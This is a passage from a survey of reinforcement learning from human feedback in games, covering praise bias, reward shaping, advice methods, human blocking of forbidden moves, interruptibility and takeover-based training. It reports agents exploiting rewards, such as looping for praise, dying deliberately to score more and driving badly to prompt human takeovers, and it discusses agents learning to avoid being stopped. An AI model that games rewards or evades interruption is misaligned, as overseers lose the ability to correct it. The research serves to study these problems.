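The trainer could also break the loop by giving −1 for each step back, which would cut the loop's value to 0.53. But people tend to praise more than they criticise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed this among 18 people playing Sophie's Kitchen, who taught a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it scores between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8 percent of a player's scores were positive. Most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suspected that players stopped criticising the robot because it didn't visibly react.

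The robot used ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75, and all but one of the players still taught it the task. A bias towards praise therefore doesn't always prevent an agent from learning. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, investigated when it does. They first checked records from 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more praise than criticism. Eight of the Tetris trainers had done so even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

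They then had 42 people train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, with discount factors from 0 to 1. The higher the factor, the less often the robot reached the water. The robots that never reached it were those whose trainers gave the most praise relative to criticism. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's scores created at least one loop that earned more praise than criticism. Only seven to ten people trained the robot at each discount factor, but the difference in results between 0 and 1 was far too large to be due to chance.

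TAMER avoids the problem by considering only immediate reward, but this has a drawback. In a repeat of the experiment, Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start when it reached the water instead of ending the round. Reaching the water therefore no longer stopped the praise, and robots with any discount factor below 1 did about equally well.

The difference appeared when the researchers blocked the usual route after training. Of the robots that had learned the task, 9 out of 19 with a factor of 0.99 still reached the water, compared with 1 out of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower one. Unlike the short-sighted robots, which had learned a route, some of the far-sighted ones had learned where the water was. But this success relied on recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is impractical in a large game. When the program concentrated on squares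 near the robot, performance fell sharply.

### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

There is a mathematical way to rule out such loops when a designer adds bonuses to a game's reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses of the form

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, gives each state a number. Their theorem is that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. A policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it, and vice versa.

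In the three-step example, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so that it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, the second 1.1 and the third 1. Stepping back to the start gives −0.7. Walking to the goal is now worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. Going back and forth forever is worth (1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.81), which is also 3, so the loop no longer has an advantage. If the game itself gives 1 point for reaching the goal, the direct walk is worth 3.81 and the loop still 3.

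This works because the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, and the two amounts cancel exactly after discounting. Only the negative of the starting square's potential remains, which is the same for every route. The goal's potential must be 0 for this to hold. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any bonus of another form can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

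Klassen (2016), a lecture on the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a real case from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The theorem doesn't make spontaneous praise safe, because a trainer would have to take back the right amount of it whenever the agent left a good position. It also wouldn't help an agent that ignores the game's score, as TAMER does. With no other reward, the walk and the loop are both worth 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Even in ordinary games, a safe bonus doesn't always help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its effect on learning speed depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the game's own rewards. Shifting the whole potential up or down can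 make the bonus more useful.

### What people mean by a score

People sometimes seem to use scores to suggest the agent's next move instead of judging its last one. In Sophie's Kitchen, players could click on an object to show what a score was about. The researchers told them that scores were feedback, but 15 of the 18 praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing useful with it yet, so they were presumably telling it what to pick up next. The learning algorithm couldn't use the praise that way and credited it to whatever the robot had just done. Many players eventually noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

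The agent's behaviour can also affect how often people give feedback. Knox and colleagues programmed some Tetris agents to make deliberately worse moves whenever their trainers became less active, to try to regain their attention. This produced no significant increase in feedback across all trainers. Feedback did seem to increase among successful trainers, whose agents played well enough for their play to get worse, but the evidence was weak and the group small. Agents that always played their top-rated move ended up playing better than those that made deliberately worse moves, perhaps because feedback on bad moves doesn't help an agent choose between good ones.

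A more basic problem is that people may give the same move different scores at different times. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Online participants scored each step from −50 to 50, unaware that the researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, then acceptably for every group in the third. People were apparently scoring improvement, since the first step of the third round received an average score of 9.8 from those who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen acceptable behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

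MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a learning algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose three moves are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent nearly always plays the worst, the middle move has an advantage of about 0.3 and deserves praise. If the agent nearly always plays the best, the same middle move has an advantage of about −0.4. Once the agent always plays the best move, that move's advantage is 0, so the trainer can stop praising it. COACH uses the score f to adjust the policy directly:

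θ ← θ + α f ∇ ln π(a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. Praise always makes an action more likely. When the person gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change.

In TAMER, by contrast, mild praise can make an agent stop doing what it was praised for. The researchers showed this with a small wheeled robot, which they praised many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball and then taught to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They praised it once for this, and it drove off. The model had predicted a much higher score than a single key press gave, so its predicted score for staying fell below the one for driving.

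COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the only trainer was a co-author who knew how to exploit COACH's strengths, so the result is weak evidence of how it would work for ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep networks, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that the extension worked with pixel input.

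COACH also requires trainers to notice how the agent's policy is changing. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting scores on recordings instead of during training. The eight volunteers in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* rated a fixed set of clips from simulated control tasks, so an agent's improvement couldn't shift their standards. But they also couldn't correct the agent's new mistakes as it made them.

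### Fifty trainers and a simulated replacement

Most early studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested their system, GUIDE, with 50 adults who had no knowledge of the algorithm or the games. GUIDE replaces the two keys with a window in which the trainer moves the mouse up and down to give a continuous score. It applies each score to what the agent was doing one or two seconds earlier, depending on the game, and adds it to the game's own reward.

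Each person trained an agent for ten minutes. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict that person's scores, and its predictions then replaced the person's scores for another ten minutes of training. The three games were a simplified version of Bowling, a maze with a hidden treasure, and hide-and-seek in a maze against a scripted opponent.

In the maze games, GUIDE agents had success rates up to 30 percent higher than agents that used the same algorithm without a person, and they reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, they also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In the treasure maze, human feedback seemed to help mainly by making agents explore faster early on, though the other agents later caught up in exploration. However, the researchers measured exploration using only the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of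 cognitive tests.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The agent in this version made one decision per roll, choosing the starting position and the curve together, and received the game's reward right after the roll. A trainer's feedback could not come much sooner than that, which fits the suspicion that much of what people contributed in the original Bowling study was feedback that arrived before the game's reward.

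GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99 and adds people's scores directly to the reward, which is risky given the loop experiments. The maze games probably reduced this risk somewhat, because rounds lasted at most 15 seconds and the agent lost a point for each step. It is also unclear how much the simulated trainer helped. Zhang and colleagues checked it by looking at examples of its predictions, which doesn't show how the agents would have done in the second ten minutes without it.

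In the two maze games, an automatic reward could also replace the human trainers. Experts had written it to give points for exploring and for getting close to the target, and the researchers used it as an upper limit on performance. The 15 trainers with the best cognitive scores came closer to this limit than the whole group. Tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted a trainer's success, and quick reactions were associated with better results in hide-and-seek. The researchers describe the overall link between test scores and agent performance as significant, but the correlation they report is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the strength of the link is unknown.

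## People advising on moves: Pac-Man

A score is a clumsy way to tell an agent what to do next, as players of Sophie's Kitchen found when they praised a bowl that was still on the shelf. Advice is more direct, whether it is a rule that covers many situations or a label on a single move.

### Rules written by a watcher

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a system that lets a person watch a Q-learning agent and write instructions for it in a simple programming language. The system turns each instruction into extra units in the neural network that estimates the agent's action values. Ordinary training can then adjust or override the instruction.

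*Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides on a 1994 version of the work, gives the example of a rule for moving east and then north when an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north. The test game used a 7 × 7 grid, according to *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review of the same work. The agent collected rewards, avoided obstacles and fled from enemies or killed them. A round ended after 500 steps or when an enemy caught the agent.

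The researchers trained agents for 1,000 rounds, gave them one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. The agents without advice also trained for 3,000 rounds, so the advised agents had no extra practice.

| Advice about | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Moves survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
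| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Being surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four kinds of advice raised the total reward, and the content of the advice affected how the agent played. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of enemies captured, while agents given advice about being surrounded survived longest.

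Agents reached about the same reward whether they received the advice at the start, after 1,000 rounds or after 2,000. But in RLGame, human games seemed to help less after long self-play, possibly because Maclin and Shavlik put the rule directly into the network, whereas RLGame's networks had to learn from a few dozen games.

Maclin and Shavlik relied on later training to weaken bad advice gradually. Nandivada lists this "washing out" as part of the design, but the four pieces of advice in the table were all meant to help, so these results don't show how long a bad rule would last. A rule that leads the agent into danger would probably be corrected sooner than one that keeps it away from a good part of the board, because the agent may never go there and learn that the rule is wrong.

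### Turning labels into probabilities

Writing rules takes some programming skill. *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, proposed a method in which a person only labels the agent's moves "right" or "wrong". This resembles scoring in TAMER, but the program uses the labels as evidence about which move is best, not as reward.

Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and d the number of "right" labels a move has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the move is good is then

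P(good) = C^d / [C^d + (1 − C)^d]

This is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. A good move gets each "right" label with probability C and each "wrong" label with probability 1 − C, and these swap for a bad move. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out, so only the difference between their counts, d, matters. With C at 0.8 and d at 3, the formula gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones would give the same answer. A move with no labels stays at 0.5, and a single "wrong" lowers it to 0.2. If the teacher is guessing, C is 0.5 and the labels don't change the probability.

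The agent also estimates from experience the probability that each move is best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each move and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Griffith and colleagues further assumed that the teacher has a single best move in mind, so a "right" for one move also counts against the others.

That assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a new agent in C2 on the twelve-square board gives each of its four moves a probability of 0.25, and "up" then receives three labels marking it as correct. If only one move can be best, the probability of "up" rises to 0.955. If the agent judges each move separately, the unlabelled moves keep their 0.5 and the probability of "up" rises only to 0.40.

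The multiplication also lets experience outweigh bad advice. Suppose a teacher has mistakenly given three "right" labels to the step into the pit, but the agent's experience gives "up" a probability of 97 percent and each other move 1 percent. With C at 0.8, the labels favour the pit over any other move by 64 to 1. The agent still goes up about 60 percent of the time, and that share will grow as it gains experience.

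Setting C too high removes this protection. At 0.99, the same three labels put the odds at 970,299 to 1 in favour of the pit, and the agent steps into it more than 99.9 percent of the time. At 1, a single label reduces every other move's probability to zero, and experience can't raise it again because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on a small version of Pac-Man, a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating both, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it and 1 for each step. The teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80 percent of the time. Setting C to 1 sped up learning, presumably because correct labels soon outnumbered wrong ones. The researchers warn that overestimating C can still lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. Setting C to 0.55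 made the agent learn about as slowly as it did without labels.

They also compared policy shaping with three older methods that turn labels into numerical bonuses. With a perfect teacher, policy shaping did much better than the others. When only 55 percent of labels were correct, it did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent with no teacher, while the other three did worse. One of them, which added the bonus to the game's reward, sometimes made Pac-Man move back and forth between two squares until the ghost came close.

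However, the comparison somewhat favored policy shaping, which received the true value of C in each test, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. Even so, one of the older methods beat policy shaping in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80 percent of the time.

### Twenty-six people against a simulated teacher

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched five-minute recordings of Pac-Man games that the researchers had played, and pressed one key to label an action correct and another to label it bad. Pac-Man paused briefly after every move, so it was clear which move a label referred to. The labels then guided a Q-learning agent through 1,000 games, with C set at 0.7 for every volunteer.

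Because the volunteers worked from recordings, they all judged exactly the same moves, but they never saw the agent learn and couldn't correct its mistakes. The table gives the agent's average score over the 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
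| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher on both boards, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. The simulated teacher knew only one winning way to play and marked other moves "wrong" even when they would also have won, while people could approve of several good routes. A simulated teacher that accepted every winning move might have matched them, so the result doesn't prove that people have a special talent for teaching.

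The labels helped the agent learn faster but did not make it stronger in the end, because Q-learning always finds the best policy on boards this small, with or without a teacher.

### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label about 30 percent of the time. They may have thought those moves were fine, been unsure about them or stopped paying attention. Cederborg and colleagues interpreted the silence in the same data in different ways and found that agents learned faster when they treated it as "good", even with data from volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

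The choice of recordings may explain much of this. Pac-Man won some of the recorded games, whereas a player moving at random almost always dies. Separately, labelling every recorded move "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad". Treating silence as approval therefore steered the agent towards the moves of a fairly competent player. In live training, where a beginner makes mostly poor moves, doing the same could be harmful.

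The instructions to teachers also mattered. After the volunteers had labelled the recordings without guidance about silence, 13 were told that Pac-Man would treat silence as "good" and the other 13 that it would treat silence as "bad". They then watched mirror images of the same recordings, so that they wouldn't recognise them. The "bad" instruction made little difference. The "good" instruction lowered the score on the second board from 413 to 371, which eliminated the volunteers' advantage over the simulated teacher. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since both groups watched the same number of recordings.

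But the instructions changed the standard for judging moves as well as the meaning of silence. The researchers asked the "good" group to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and the "correct" key only when they were sure it had taken the best action. People may therefore have criticized many reasonable moves or withheld praise for them, and this stricter marking alone could have caused the damage.

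An adviser's silence can also mean that the last instruction still applies. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019) tests an agent that makes this assumption. When a simulated adviser gave frequent, accurate advice, this agent clearly outperformed another advice-taking agent. Both agents used the advice only when they had little confidence in their own policy, which is another way to limit the influence of a bad adviser.

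### The cost of an occasional mistake

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also used advice from real people during training. Ten volunteers each trained five agents on a Pac-Man board the same size as Griffith's, with two pellets and one ghost. Each training run lasted 30,000 games and took 60 to 90 minutes. To keep this bearable, the researchers asked for advice on only about 1 percent of moves, mostly early in training, and let people slow the game down while advising.

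The study compared four uses of the same advice. The program could add a bonus to the game's reward, add it to the agent's value estimates, or sometimes let the person's recommendation decide the move. The fourth method, action biasing, adds the bonus only while the agent is choosing a move. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + B H(s, a)

where H is positive for the recommended move and negative for the others, and the weight B shrinks as training goes on. Action biasing was also the older method that had beaten policy shaping in one of Griffith's tests. With real people, it was the best of the four.

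Because this method changes the choice of move directly, a mistaken recommendation can override the agent's value estimates even when they are correct. Suppose an agent in C2 values going up at 0.8 and stepping into the pit at −1, and a person recommends the pit by mistake. If H is 1 for the pit and −1 for "up", and B starts at 1, the pit totals 0 and "up" totals −0.2. If the program keeps the recommendation, the agent will prefer the pit until B falls below 0.9, which would take 3,000 games at the rate Yu and colleagues used in Pac-Man.

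Yu and colleagues call this problem the "error curse". They addressed it with a program that chose one of the four methods at the start of each game, favouring those that had recently earned the most reward. In Pac-Man, the program did better than any single method. It mostly used action biasing, and the researchers think that occasional games with the less direct methods reduced the effect of people's mistakes. That is plausible, but they didn't trace what happened after individual mistakes in the human runs, so switching may have helped for other reasons.

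Experiments with simulated teachers showed the effect of errors more clearly. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole by moving a cart left or right, so advice that was right half the time conveyed no information. With such advice, all four methods did badly, and the one that sometimes let the teacher choose the move never settled on a policy. That method and action biasing suffered most from a poor teacher, although they were the two best with real people in Pac-Man. When people advised on pole balancing, which they found harder, all four methods did only slightly better than learning alone.

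People again did better than a simulated teacher in Pac-Man. Like Cederborg and colleagues, the researchers found that this was because the simulated teacher rejected other ways of winning. For example, it seldom recommended moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes recommended it to reach food sooner.

Advice early in training worked better than advice spread throughout or saved until late. But the method favoured this result, because B fell steadily towards zero over the 30,000 games, which gave late advice little weight however good it was.

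### Spending a limited amount of advice

If a teacher can comment on only one move in a hundred, the choice of moves matters. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor studied this choice in 2013, using programs as the teachers. Each teacher already played well and had a budget, a fixed number of times it could tell the student which move to make.

The simplest way to use a limited amount of advice is to give it all at the start. Another is to save it for states where the choice of action matters most. A program can measure this as the gap between its highest and lowest action values in a state. In A1 on the twelve-square board, going up and going right are both worth 0.66, so advice on which to choose would not help. In C2, going up is worth 0.9 and stepping into the pit is worth −1, a gap of 1.9. In Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor found that advice in important states helped more than the same amount given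 early.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because Yu and colleagues compared early advice with later advice but didn't test whether people should save advice for particular states.

A teacher can make its advice budget last even longer by advising only when the student is about to make a mistake in an important state, but it then needs to know the student's intended move in advance. Burn and colleagues describe a later variation, from 2016, in which the student asks for help when it thinks a state is important and the teacher answers only if it agrees, so the teacher doesn't have to watch all the time.

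Burn and colleagues compared these three program-led strategies with human teachers in Frogger. The 49 teachers, all college students, had at most 5,000 moves and ten minutes. They could rewind the game and play the frog themselves. The agent then finished its training alone.

| Teacher | Final average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 26.38 |
| Program, important states | 44.80 |
| Program, mistakes in important states | 42.46 |
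| Program, when the student asks | 41.78 |
| People | 40.96 |

Ten minutes of human help achieved most of what the programs did. The programs also had an advantage, because their teacher was the best agent from earlier training on the same game.

The people were not very careful with their budgets. Most used theirs up within the first 100 of the agent's roughly 5,000 lives. The system also treated every moment without a key press as an instruction to stay still, so it counted those moments against the budget and trained the agent on them.

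How well an agent played right after being taught was a poor predictor of how well it eventually played. Burn and colleagues split the teachers into two groups by how well their agents played at the end of the human session. After the agents trained further on their own, those from the worse group averaged 42.22 and those from the better group 39.27. The researchers suspect that teachers in the worse group had shown their agents more of the game. They continued each person's agent in 30 runs, which makes the averages precise, but all 1,470 runs came from only 49 lessons.

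## People blocking moves and taking the controls: Atari and driving games

In most of the Pac-Man systems, the agent's own experience could outweigh advice, good or bad. That is acceptable when the worst result of a mistake is a lost game. If some mistakes must never happen, a person needs to be able to stop a move or play in the agent's place.

### Blocking moves in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a game without ever causing an outcome that a person had forbidden. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent has to try a bad move, or one like it, to learn that it is bad.

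An Atari agent does no real harm by dying, so the researchers invented an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these by changing the agent's direction at the last moment or blocking a shot, and so didn't need to be good at the games.

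A person watched a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and checked each move before the game carried it out. If the move would cause the forbidden outcome, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The program stored each situation, the agent's move and whether the person had blocked it. A neural network classifier then learned from these records to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers set it to block doubtful moves, since blocking a safe move does less harm than allowing a forbidden one.

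In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no forbidden outcomes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which is still 100 deaths per million frames of training.

Road Runner was harder partly because there are more ways to die, and partly because an agent can score more by dying. If it loses a life at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the unfamiliar second level. The classifier was unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and with an early version the death rate eventually rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the classifier's 20,000 training frames. This cut the average death rate from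 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a few human labelling errors had apparently caused many of the deaths.

The Pong classifier also worked on other agents without further training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A person may therefore be able to label examples once and use the classifier for several agents. But the forbidden outcome in Pong was about as simple as possible, and the overseers were two of the study's authors, who knew what kind of examples the classifier needed.

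### Why the penalised agent kept offending

Blocking would be unnecessary if a large enough penalty could teach the agent to follow the rule. To test this, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that a human blocked at first but that were later only penalized for breaking the rule. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so no agent could gain by breaking the rule. The Space Invaders test was weaker, because the learning algorithm capped all rewards and penalties at 1 point.

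The penalised agents broke the rules much less often than agents without oversight, but they never stopped. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty. Training on other situations keeps changing the network until it rates the forbidden move as acceptable again. The agent then tries the move, is penalised and learns to avoid it again.

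The researchers tested this explanation by counting how often a blocked Pong agent still tried to enter the zone. They varied whether the agent chose its moves partly at random and whether it was still learning.

| How the agent chose moves | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly by chance | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated move | 0.079 | 0 |

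Random moves don't explain why agents kept attempting forbidden moves. An agent that always played its top-rated move made more attempts while it was still learning, and the attempts fell only when its learning was switched off. Even after another agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

A blocked agent therefore forgets too, so the classifier has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. The classifier doesn't forget, because its own training has ended.

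The blocked agents also earned more reward than the penalised ones, but the reward appears to include the penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the blocked agents were at playing the games.

### How much human time blocking needs

The classifier needs enough examples of forbidden moves, and the person has to wait for the agent to attempt them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

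human time = time per frame × frames per forbidden attempt × forbidden attempts needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, and the agent attempted a forbidden move about once every 166 frames. At that rate, collecting the 120 examples of forbidden moves that the classifier needed takes about 4.4 hours.

The method was quick because the agent makes many mistakes early in training. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent attempted a forbidden move only about once every 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with that agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. An overseer therefore needs more time with a safer agent, unless someone finds a way to make the agent seek out the forbidden situations early.

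Harder games would take longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. The researchers estimated that the agents of the time might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, the fastest they thought possible, it would take 116 days without a break. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games, let alone to Minecraft.

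Handing over to a classifier still saves a lot of work. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues (2018) report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. They calculate that watching all 5 million would have taken 125 hours, but at the person's rate of about 10,000 frames an hour, it would have taken about 500.

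### What an agent learns from a replaced move

Blocking also changes the agent's experience, which can change what it learns about the rest of the game. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

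Whether this happens depends on the update rule. Suppose an agent can take a short route worth 10 points or a long route worth 8. The short route has a junction halfway along, where going on leads to the 10 points and turning off leads to 0. When the agent chooses to go on, a person makes it turn off half the time. Rewards are not discounted, and the program records the action that the agent actually carried out.

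Q-learning updates the short route using the value of the best action at the junction. Continuing has earned 10 points whenever the agent was allowed to do it, so the short route is still worth 10. Sarsa instead uses the value of the next action, which could be either the action the agent chose or the one it carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) calls the first version virtual Sarsa and the second empirical Sarsa.

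| Learner | Next action used in the update | Value of the short route | Route it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available | 10 | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chosen by the agent | 10 | Short |
| Empirical Sarsa | Carried out | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Long |

Which result is better depends on whether the person will keep diverting the agent after training. The agent should take the short route and collect 10 points if the person will be gone. Otherwise the long route is better, because it earns 8 points and the short one earns an average of 5.

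Empirical Sarsa accounts for diversions only at later steps. If the agent reaches the junction anyway, it will still try to go on, because the program has assigned every 0 to turning off and going on keeps its value of 10 there.

The result also depends on what the program records. If it records the agent's choice instead of the action carried out, "going on" leads to 10 points half the time and 0 the other half, so its value falls to 5 even under Q-learning. The penalty in the Atari study similarly counts against the move the agent chose, because the researchers wanted the agent to learn that forbidden moves were bad. Orseau and Armstrong were concerned with the opposite case, in which the person's reasons for stepping in have nothing to do with the task.

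Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can still learn the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so a person can't block the same move every time. In the example, an agent that always had to turn off would never discover the 10 points. The probability of an interruption may approach 1 during training, but it must rise slowly enough that the agent keeps exploring. Standard Sarsa lacks this guarantee, although a simple change to its update can provide it.

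These proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, not to neural networks, which the Atari agents used and which can forget. Langlois and Everitt also show that empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution to converge to, because changing the policy can change when the person steps in.

Agents that learn to ignore interruptions can also fail to learn to avoid real dangers. Langlois and Everitt trained agents on two small grid games. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, which made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not try to avoid being stopped, but they also drank the whisky, because their updates did not account for changes to the moves they chose. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa avoided both the whisky and being stopped.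 To train an agent that accepts interruptions but avoids the whisky, the designer has to record the random moves as part of the game and the supervisor's interruptions as external to it.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Blocking a move marks it as wrong, while correcting it also shows the agent the right move. Corrections are especially useful for imitation learning, because recordings of good play rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

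Suppose an imitator drives a lap of 1,000 moves, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each move. If it can't recover from its first mistake, it will spend an average of about 368 moves off course. On a lap twice as long, the average roughly triples to 1,136, because a mistake is more likely and more moves are left after it. An imitator that recovers on the next move spends only about one move in 1,000 off course, however long the lap is.

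Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this in 2011 with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on recordings of an expert. The policy then plays, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The program adds these examples to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and repeats. If the policy tends to drift towards the left edge of the track, the next round of data will include many examples of how to steer back from there.

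As *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) summarises, interactive methods such as DAgger make errors grow linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the game. This only works if recovery is possible, so labels from just before a kart falls off the track can help, but labels from after the fall can't.

The first test used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where the main danger was falling off. A person supplied the steering, and the policy learned to steer from a small image of the screen. The kart stopped falling off after about 15 laps of training with DAgger. Extra laps made little difference with ordinary imitation, because the person drove them all in much the same way.

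The second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. This program jumped well before each obstacle, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to one, and agents trained only on those recordings got stuck there. The policy trained with DAgger got further. But the planning program could read the game's internal state and label any situation instantly, so the Mario result is weak evidence of how well a person could serve as the expert.

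DAgger is hard for a real person to use. Someone who labels the policy's situations while it drives has to steer a kart that doesn't respond to their steering. In the general form of the method, control can also switch at random between the expert and the learner. Peng, Mo and colleagues call this unrealistic for a human participant in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023). A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over and then trains the policy to imitate what the person did.

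### Taking the wheel in driving games

HG-DAgger learns from what the person did but discards what the agent was doing before and between takeovers. Proxy value propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses both. The person watches the agent drive and holds down a button to take control. During a takeover, the program records the person's action and the one the agent would have taken. It then trains the value function to give the first a value of 1 and the second a value of −1, by minimising

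[ Q(s, a_person) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, a_agent) + 1 ]²

The agent receives no reward from the game. Temporal-difference learning spreads the values learned from interventions to situations in which nobody intervened, by moving each Q(s, a) towards the highest value in the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent on the twelve-square board moves from B2 to C2 and is about to go right into the pit when a person takes over and goes up. In C2, the value of "up" moves towards 1 and the value of "right" moves towards −1. Once the value of "up" reaches 1, the earlier move into C2 has a target of 0.9 if γ is 0.9.

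The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler method, giving a reward of 1 whenever the person was driving, but the agent learned to drive badly so that the person would keep taking over. A reward of −1 for the agent's rejected actions couldn't fix this, because the car never carried out those actions and the program had no next state to learn from.

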